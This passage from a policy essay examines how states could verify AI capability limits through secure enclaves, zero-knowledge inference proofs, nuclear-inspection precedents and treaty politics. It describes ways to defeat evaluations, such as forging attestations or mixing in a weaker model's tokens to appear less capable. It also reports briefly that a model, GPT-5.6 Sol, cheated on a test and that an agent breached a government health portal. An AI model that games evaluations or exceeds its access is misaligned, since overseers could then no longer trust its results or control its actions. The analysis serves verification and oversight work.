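1. The company registers the hash of its weights with the inspectorate.
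2. Both sides read the program that will load the model, run the tasks and calculate the score. The company looks for any route by which weights could leave. The inspectors look for anything that would hold the model back, such as a tight limit on its reasoning. They record the program's hash.
3. The processor starts the program inside the TEE and signs a statement, called an attestation, with a secret key that belongs to the hardware. The attestation contains the hash of the loaded program and a new public encryption key. Both sides check that this is the program they approved.
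4. The company encrypts its weights for the TEE, and the inspectors do the same with their tasks. Only the program inside can decrypt them.
5. The program hashes the weights and stops if the hash differs from the registered one. Otherwise it runs the tasks and releases the agreed result, for example "31 of 200", with a signature that ties the result to that model and those tasks.
6. The TEE erases its memory. Later, the machines that run the deployed model can attest to the hash of the weights they have loaded, and the inspectors compare it with the registered one.

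A drawback of the second step is that the company can study the inspectors' harness and learn how they draw out a model's abilities. Schnabl and colleagues avoid this by making only the basic software public. The auditor's own test code runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can access. That code stays secret, so the company must let code it has not read run beside its weights.

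That risk is tolerable because each test outputs only a score. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits of information. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits, so a dishonest inspector would need about 800 billion tests to smuggle it out through the scores.

### What the working prototype costs

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that they had quantised to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The system worked but was slow because this type of TEE cannot use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

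| | Inside the TEE | On an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |

At these prices, the TEE costs almost 50 times as much as the GPU. The paper's abstract gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the comparison between the GPU and an ordinary processor without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

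This hardware is too slow for serious testing. In the third joint exercise, agents had a budget of 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at a hacking task. A model that wrote all of them at 1.84 tokens per second would take about 16 days, compared with three and a half hours on the GPU.

The lower score is also a problem because an inspectorate that shrank a model to fit a TEE could clear one that was over the limit at full size. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the GPU running the model at higher precision and with room for longer text. Their protocol lets a TEE certify that a quantised model came from a particular original, but this does not recover the lost ability.

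Larger institutions have also tried the approach. An article in Lawfare reports that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, piloted it with UK AISI and Anthropic. The article argues that it could work at scale today. That may be right for a company and a regulator that already trust each other, since neither is likely to attack the hardware, but rival states would each have to assume that the other might.

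### Whether the hardware would withstand a state

Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that secure methods for basic evaluations were "nearly solved in theory" but that existing hardware might not be secure enough for use between states. They expected that in one to four years a trusted execution environment (TEE) could reliably confirm that a tested model was the same as the trained or deployed one. They thought high confidence might take several years longer if AI chips turned out to have unfixable flaws.

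Their main worry was that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident of their security. Nvidia also did not design its GPU protection to resist advanced physical attacks, and a state that hosts the test has the chips in its own building and can take them apart. If it extracted the secret key that signs attestations, it could sign any score it liked without running a test. It could also pose as a genuine trusted execution environment and receive the inspectors' tasks in readable form. If the inspectors hosted the test, they could use the same attack to get the weights.

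Model size was another obstacle. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's protection worked on only one GPU at a time, while the trillion-weight model considered earlier would need 13. Schnabl and colleagues still listed this limit in 2025. Newer hardware may remove it, but protecting many chips also means protecting the connections between them.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, objects that a trusted execution environment (TEE) shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware. China, for example, would have to trust that an American vendor had not kept a copy of the key or built in a backdoor, perhaps at the US government's request.

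Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several vendors' TEEs, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes forgery harder but leaks more likely, since breaking any one TEE exposes the weights. Suppose a state had an independent 5% chance of breaking each of three designs. It would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of forging all three results, but a 14% chance of stealing the secrets from at least one. States should therefore run the whole model on as few designs as possible and repeat only samples of the work on the others. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, also proposes repeating computations on several different trusted systems, but combines this with isolation from outside networks, physical monitoring and wiping the memory.

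Baker and colleagues assume that any one safeguard may fail. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance alone. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three are technical, and all three have unsolved problems.

| Technical layer | How it would check a declared model | What researchers still have to solve |
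|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Showing that a finished chip matches its published design; getting well-tested open designs into leading chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Proving from that data that the chips ran only the declared work |
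| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all of a data centre's activity, and a trusted site re-runs samples | Detecting code and data written to fool a partial re-run; building tamper-proof enclosures |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while the layers based on people need much less preparation. Their scheme also covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. It would suit supervising a big training run or a mass deployment, but a state that altered a tested model and ran a few copies on a dozen chips would be well below that scale.

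Two of these problems become easier inside a mutually trusted data centre, the neutral site considered earlier. Both sides protect the chips there with walls, guards and cameras, so neither is ever alone with them. Even a flawed TEE is much more secure in this setting, because an attacker first has to get past the other side's guards. Inspectors could also fine-tune the model and work on its weights, tasks that would be hard to specify in a program both sides approve beforehand. Scher and Thiergart suggest that using inspectors in such a building may be better for these tests. The inspectors would still need the hash to confirm that the state has brought the right model.

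A trusted execution environment (TEE) inside a jointly guarded building seems the most credible arrangement for states, because an attacker would have to defeat both the TEE and the building's security. If the building is not ready, a TEE at the developer's site would protect the weights well but the inspectors' interests poorly.

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement might be "the model with this commitment gave this answer to this question". The developer runs the model and produces the proof, which anyone can check without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's hardware.

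*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to benchmark results. Its system proves that someone holds weights that achieve a claimed score, and it can later check that the same weights produced an answer in use. It reveals the model's general design but not its weights. Proofs for language models were still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of zkLLM, a system also from 2024, in which a proof for a model with 7 billion weights took 388 seconds.

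Two systems made public in November 2026 handle much larger models. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Solberg presents the other in *Sable* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
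| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 per second for 4,096 tokens |
| Extra work, each by its own yardstick | 72 to 94 times ordinary processing | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds for the same task at its stated speed. Sable's price is modest, at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

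But these systems would not yet support a capability inspection. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, about two pages of text, and an agent working on a long task needs far more. Sable handles longer texts, but its proofs gradually reveal the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct a closed model's weights. Testing a model ten times on each of the 119 hacking tasks in the third joint exercise would take 1,190 attempts. If each attempt took 20 proofs, the inspectors would have 23,800 proofs, enough to reconstruct the model.

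Both systems also prove the behaviour of a slightly different model. Ordinary AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding depends on the order of the calculations, so the same model may answer the same prompt differently. FlashProve and Sable make the calculation exact by replacing the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from conventional floating-point software matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher, so it is somewhat weaker.

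A treaty could remove the mismatch by requiring states to deploy the exact version that the inspectors tested. Solberg has written software that serves Sable's version, and with many simultaneous users it generates text at 79% of the speed of a standard compressed model. But states would probably resist rebuilding every declared model to make inspection easier.

Song proposes to leave the model as it is and check random samples of its work, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. But a developer facing a capability ban wants its model to look weak, and mixing in a poorer model's tokens would achieve that. Lowering the tolerated share of replaced tokens from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from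 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also relies on sampling. Its proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check, but each includes some of the model's weights.

The software itself may contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved the central security properties of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. But according to Help Net Security, the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and nobody has formally verified the program that generates FlashProve's proofs. Infobae reports that the time taken to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights.

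Even a perfect system of this kind would reveal the inspectors' secret questions to the developer, which has to see them to run the model. Proofs are therefore better suited to checks after the main test. An inspector could send a deployed model an ordinary question at a random moment and demand a proof that the registered model had answered it. The question would not have to be secret, and short texts would be enough. FlashProve can serve about 16 million requests before the developer has to renew its commitment, more than spot checks would need.

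### What nuclear inspectors learned from the same problem

Arms control faced a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but detailed measurements reveal how the warhead works. One answer is an information barrier, a sealed box in which a detector takes the full measurement and a computer shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together, because the host of an inspection fears that the box will leak secrets and the inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to show green.

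A trusted execution environment (TEE) does a similar job for software and raises the same two concerns. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method for inspecting warheads without ever recording the secret, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. Inspectors send neutrons through a warhead they already accept as genuine, called the template, and through the object under test. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads each detector with the opposite of the expected pattern.

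Suppose 400 neutrons should reach one detector behind a genuine warhead. The host preloads that detector with 600 counts, so the total after the test is about 1,000. At another detector, where 700 should arrive, the host preloads 300. A genuine warhead gives about 1,000 at every detector, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. A fake that lets 550 neutrons through to the first detector produces a total of 1,150, and the excess of 150 is well above the normal random variation of about 32.

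The host might cheat by preparing detectors that suit the fake. To guard against this, the inspectors choose at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the template and which goes behind the tested object. A cheating host then has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3% chance of escaping it in all of five rounds. A team including Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated the principle on blocks of metal.

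Inspectors can already check whether two AI models are identical by comparing their hashes, which is cheaper and more exact than comparing a warhead with a template. This method cannot test for prohibited capabilities, because no reference copy of a prohibited model exists, and states that had banned such models would be unlikely to agree to keep one.

Some information barriers check a property instead, such as whether an object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. This looks more like a capability limit, but the mass stays the same whoever measures it, whereas a model's score depends on the testers. Testers read a failed attempt, work out what went wrong, change the prompt or the tools and try again. If a sealed box shows them only a light for the final result, they can't see why an attempt failed.

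Inspectors could regain some of this freedom by developing their methods on practice tasks, with transcripts that both sides may read, and using the TEE only for the final run on secret tasks. Scher and Thiergart also imagine an "evaluations bot", an AI system that the states build together and trust to adapt its tests inside the protected environment. It could probe the weights directly and report only its conclusion. But both governments would have to accept that the bot was competent and that nobody had tampered with it, and they would need some way to evaluate it.

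### How much information should leave the test?

The less information leaves the TEE, the less there is to steal and the less there is to examine if someone disputes the result.

| What leaves | What the developer may lose | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Above" or "below" | Almost nothing | That the approved program produced the answer |
| A score with its uncertainty | The model's approximate rank | Whether the result was close to the limit |
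| A result for each task | A map of the model's strengths and weaknesses | Unexplained gaps between similar tasks |
| Full transcripts | The model's reasoning and methods | Cheating, refusals, bugs and poor prompts |

Past tests suggest that a one-word output would often hide a mistake. In the first joint exercise, Singapore's mathematics score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the teams compared logs. If the limit had been 93% and the output a single word, the inspectorate would have certified the model as lawful and had no reason to check again. METR could likewise identify GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only by examining what the model had done.

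Longer outputs would let a dishonest inspector smuggle out only a small fraction of a model's weights, though developers might still object to the risk. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, so an attempt of 2.5 million tokens could carry about 5 megabytes. All 1,190 attempts on the hacking tasks together could carry about 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of a one-terabyte model. A better reason to withhold transcripts is that a competitor could train on them. The transcripts also contain the test questions, so inspectors have a reason to keep them from the developer.

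A sealed record could reconcile much of this. The TEE would encrypt and store the full transcripts, and release a short result and a hash of the transcripts. The states could split the decryption key so that neither could open the record alone. In a dispute, reviewers would open only the transcripts of the disputed tasks, in a guarded room, and use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered them. The inspectorate would have to retire any task that the developer saw. The record would be a target for theft as long as it existed, so the treaty should set a date for its destruction.

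The parties could also repeat the test instead of storing everything. They have the hash of the model and the approved program, so they can closely recreate the conditions. Rounding differences may still change the model's answers, which is one reason exact whole-number versions of the model could be useful to inspectors even without the proofs.

Extra evidence matters most when a check fails. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a failed hash comparison does not show what caused the mismatch. A state may have swapped the model, or a cosmic ray may have flipped one bit in a chip's memory. Inspectors who excuse every mismatch as a malfunction will let states cheat safely, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Repeating the check on other machines would resolve most innocent mismatches, since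 a random fault should not recur. A swapped model would fail again unless the state had put the right one back.

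## What do states give up when they admit inspectors?

A state that hides a model's weights from inspectors still reveals other secrets. The inspectors walk through its buildings, talk to its staff and learn how capable its best model is, and their government could use this information in a later crisis. Negotiators faced the same problem with missiles, reactors and biological laboratories, and it explains much about which arms treaties exist.

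### Too little access, or too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so rarely let inspectors look wherever they like. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would be better off if they could agree on the same outcome without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but unrestricted inspections can remove that fear.

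Coe and Vaynman argue that states reveal more to inspectors than the inspectors came to check. Someone who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A treaty with inspections therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement, as Coe and Vaynman call it, is that inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. The security requirement is that inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own arms, than keep the treaty.

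States can do without inspectors if spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough from outside. Otherwise, a treaty is possible only if some level of inspector access meets both requirements.

In the formal model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They could increase the monitoring until they were certain to notice any cheating, and the monitoring state would then be no worse off than without a deal. The obstacle to arms control in this model is what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying, since mutual distrust alone is not enough to prevent a deal.

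### A treaty that works and one that cannot

A much simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a state would gain 30 units of security by secretly training a prohibited model and getting away with it. If the inspectors caught it and the treaty collapsed, it would lose 20. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay when

20p ≥ 30(1 − p),

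so p has to be at least 60%. Suppose also that the treaty is worth 10 units to the other state. That state will keep its word only if it could gain no more than 10 by exploiting what its inspectors have learned.

| Access | Chance of catching a violation | Rival's gain from secrets at a commercial laboratory | Rival's gain at a laboratory that shares its site with weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
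| Written declarations | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Scheduled visits | 50% | 2 | 8 |
| Visits at short notice | 70% | 5 | 14 |
| Permanent inspectors | 90% | 12 | 25 |

At the commercial laboratory, visits at short notice meet both requirements, whereas scheduled visits would miss too much and permanent inspectors would learn too much. At the shared site, no arrangement meets both. Scheduled visits are safe for the host but catch only half of all violations, and anything stricter gives the rival more than the treaty is worth to the host. Both governments could sincerely want the ban and still be unable to agree on inspections there.

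In the model, inspectors sometimes miss a violation but never accuse an innocent state. This fits AI badly because capability tests can err in both directions, as METR's widely differing figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain because a state that complied may still be punished. The range of workable treaties is therefore probably narrower for AI than a table like this one suggests.

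### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, and states have still controlled many of them. The trade-off depends on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and on how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need more intrusive access to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

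In the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain resisted them, partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had. In a 1932 paper that Coe and Vaynman quote, the Admiralty admitted that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", a risk Britain could accept only as long as other countries didn't know.

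AI is close to the worst case on both counts. The same weights can be used to tutor a student or attack a power station, and companies, armies and intelligence agencies all use large models. A ban defined by capability avoids part of the difficulty because it applies to any model above the limit, whoever owns it, so inspectors don't have to determine what the model is for. But states also give up the civilian benefits of the banned models. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could likewise have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made violations easier to detect but might have harmed their economies too much.

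Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that improved AI analysis lets inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same data. Power records that show whether a company has made an undeclared training run might also reveal, to a good enough analyst, how efficient its methods are. At the shared site in the table, better analysis might raise the detection rate for scheduled visits from 50% to 65%, but if it also raised the rival's gain from 8 to 12, there would still be no acceptable treaty. Daley adds that domestic opponents can use any remaining uncertainty to demand still more access. Better analysis could also let inspectors reach the same confidence while collecting less data, so the net effect depends on what the treaty lets them keep and study.

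### Three inspections a year, or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert.

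If the instruments picked up 50 suspicious tremors a year and the inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would have a 6% chance of finding a single hidden test, and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten of the tremors were hidden tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 50% with three visits and 81% with seven. Seven visits would have been a much better deterrent to a serious testing programme, but neither number could have ruled out a single test. Real inspectors would have done better than these figures because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites first.

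The talks on a full ban failed. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year covered tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, which each side could watch for from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. The model predicts this outcome, though it's hard to believe that four more visits a year would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the result.

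### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq often obstructed the inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators established that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman, relying largely on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors had good reason to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security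 Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. Almost all the obstructed visits involved such sites, and captured recordings show Saddam's senior officials discussing the danger.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too strong, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and American law had called for Saddam's removal since 1998. But the episode shows that an international staff does not rule out espionage. In principle, a neutral inspectorate could learn everything and report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it to keep the rest secret.

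The misreading of Saddam's motives may be the more important lesson for AI. If China kept inspectors out of one floor of a laboratory, American officials could not easily tell whether it was hiding a prohibited model or an unrelated secret. They might well assume it was hiding a prohibited model, as they assumed Iraq was hiding weapons.

### The germ weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then built an enormous secret biological weapons programme. From 1995 the member states negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories and plants, allow visits to them, and accept investigations of suspected violations.

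On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not make violations easier to verify and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he was claiming that the protocol failed both requirements. His argument had some force, because a plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons, so inspectors would have to look closely at the strains and processes that drug companies most want to protect.

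Six weeks later, The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a small germ factory that the government had built from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Inspectors might have asked awkward questions about it. Still, European governments with large drug industries supported the protocol, and the Bush administration was hostile to several other treaties at the time. The American refusal is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it appears from Mahley's speech.

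The Biological Weapons Convention fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that states will not agree to a ban they cannot monitor. One explanation is that the temptation to cheat looked small in 1972, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons unilaterally. Few governments will think the temptation to cheat is small under a ban on superintelligence.

### What an AI inspection exposes

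A spy who copies a model's weights has the capability itself, as long as he has the chips to run it, while one who photographs a warhead still needs factories, nuclear material and years of work. The security requirement is therefore much harder to meet for AI, which is why technical protection of the weights matters so much.

A capability ban would, however, reduce what a thief could gain. Every lawful model would be below the prohibited level, so a stolen one would have only capabilities that the thief's own country was allowed to develop. The best American and Chinese models might both be just under the limit, in which case either country could lose little if the other stole its model. The loss would be far greater if the thief came from a country with no advanced models. Stolen training methods would still help a state that meant to break the treaty.

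Test results are valuable even if nothing leaks. Suppose regular inspections showed that the best American model had a time horizon of 20 hours and the best Chinese one 10. If time horizons double every four months, Beijing would know that it was about four months behind. It might be relieved or put more money into catching up. Public releases already give a rough idea of each country's position, but inspections would also cover models that companies keep for internal use. A state whose rivals overestimated its strength could dread inspection as much as Britain did in 1932.

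The leading state gives up more under the same inspection, because its secrets would help its rival more than the rival's would help it. Daley doubts that a state expecting its lead to become decisive would accept even an agreement that only requires each side to declare and monitor large training runs. The United States is ahead, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A leader unsure of keeping its position has more reason to want warning of what its rival is doing.

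Openness, however, can make a state more willing to accept inspections. During the Cold War, American officials believed that the Soviet Union could learn a great deal from American newspapers and public debates, while the United States learned little in return. Coe and Vaynman say this is why the United States tended to favour inspections and the Soviet Union tended to resist them. American AI companies publish system cards, employ people who talk to journalists, and have invited outside evaluators. The United States might therefore gain more new information from inspections than China would, even though it has more to protect.

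### How export controls can keep inspectors out

A government's own laws could prohibit inspections it had agreed to. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rules explicitly include letting a foreign person inspect an item if doing so reveals controlled technology. A Chinese inspector reading training code in California could therefore need a licence that the US government would normally refuse.

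The US government has also considered controlling the weights themselves. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply. Under such a rule, an American company would need permission to send its model to a neutral data centre abroad for testing.

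An export restriction that bars foreign nationals from accessing a model also bars foreign inspectors, unless the rule exempts them. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models raise this problem for the kind of model an inspectorate would most want to test.

Remote testing may not avoid the difficulty. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The department was targeting Chinese organisations that rent computing power abroad. But a Chinese inspector who tested a model over the internet would also be using advanced American chips remotely, and drafters would have to make sure the rules allowed it.

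China would need legal exceptions for inspectors too. Its Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the transfer of important data abroad, and since 2023 its Counter-Espionage Law has covered any documents or data that concern national security. An inspector's ordinary notes could fall under either law.

American export rules contain a standing exception that lets nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors receive the equipment they need. Drafters of an AI treaty could follow this precedent and require each state to pass a similar exception, broad enough to cover weights, code and conversations, before the treaty's obligations took effect. The US has shown no sign of offering one.

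### What governments have said

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump has since declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

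These statements concern regulation by global bodies and do not mention two governments inspecting each other. On 20 November 2026 Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". He did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

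China is much friendlier to international institutions, at least in general terms. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI and calls for testing systems based on their level of risk. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold back other countries. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. None of this commits China to opening its laboratories to foreign inspectors, and China could easily cite sovereignty as a reason to refuse them.

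States without frontier developers have asked for more. In September, Finland's president published an appeal for an international institution. These countries would give up little, since they have few secrets for inspectors to find, but they are exposed to other countries' models. In 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data, according to VOA. Their support is sincere, but it is weak evidence of whether a country with a frontier model would accept the same inspections.

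### What followed the September dialogue

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of September, which are nearly identical. Besides the incident channel, they set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. The White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence", while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The difference could matter later because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Negotiators of a ban on superintelligence would have to specify that it did not cover chatbots.

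On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the dialogue has come to capability inspection. Such an exchange would help the two countries understand each other's test results, and perhaps settle on a common method, but neither would have to let the other test its models.

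A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the U.S.-China incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information, which is also a problem, on a larger scale, for states that admit inspectors.

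After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The promise would be extremely hard to verify, since an outsider watching a missile launch cannot tell whether a person approved it.

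In two months, the two governments had widened the list of topics they would discuss, and Washington had tightened its chip controls. Neither government had accepted any right of access. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Can inspection make a state safer?

Advocates of verification reply that states also gain from inspection. A state that admits inspectors can send its own, so it learns what its rival is building, gets earlier warning of a dangerous advance, and has less reason to race on the basis of rumours. Shih and colleagues make a version of this argument. Daley thinks early warning alone could justify some monitoring, even without a limit on capability, if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last.

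States still face this trade-off when inspections are reciprocal. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can both arm, and their main results still hold. Each state has to be safe from what the other learns, and leaks in both directions don't cancel out if each makes a surprise attack more tempting.

Negotiators have sometimes reached agreement by limiting what inspectors can see. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and sensitive factories. In the second round, the United States asked for permanent access to only one missile plant, with a sensor that could identify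 a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both sides knew that this would miss some violations. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. These changes led to the treaty of 1987.

The American sensor worked because a banned missile has a recognisable size and shape. A prohibited AI capability has no such outward sign, so inspectors would find it harder to limit what they see and still learn enough. But the second lesson still applies to AI. A government may discover that some of the secrecy its agencies or companies demand protects them from embarrassment more than it protects the country.

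Whether inspections are acceptable depends heavily on what each government thinks superintelligence would do. If both governments fear losing control of it, the treaty is worth more to them. Suppose its value to the monitoring state in the earlier example rises from 10 to 20, and the loss from getting caught rises from 20 to 40. The inspectors then need only a 43% chance of catching a violation, and scheduled and short-notice visits both become acceptable, even at the laboratory that shares its site with weapons work. If a state instead expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, the gain from cheating might rise from 30 to 180. The inspectors would then need a 90% chance of catching a violation. Only permanent inspectors provide that, and they learn too much at either site.

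The American government seems to hold both beliefs, since Trump worries that the technology may be too powerful while Bessent wants to stay ahead in it. Such positions can shift. Vaynman's later book on arms control, discussed in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

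## Would military and intelligence systems be inspected?

Governments would object most strongly to inspection of the models that their armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Existing AI laws and agreements avoid the problem by exempting those models. A ban on superintelligence could not easily do the same, because a government could then build an otherwise prohibited model in a military laboratory without breaking the treaty.

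### How present law treats national security

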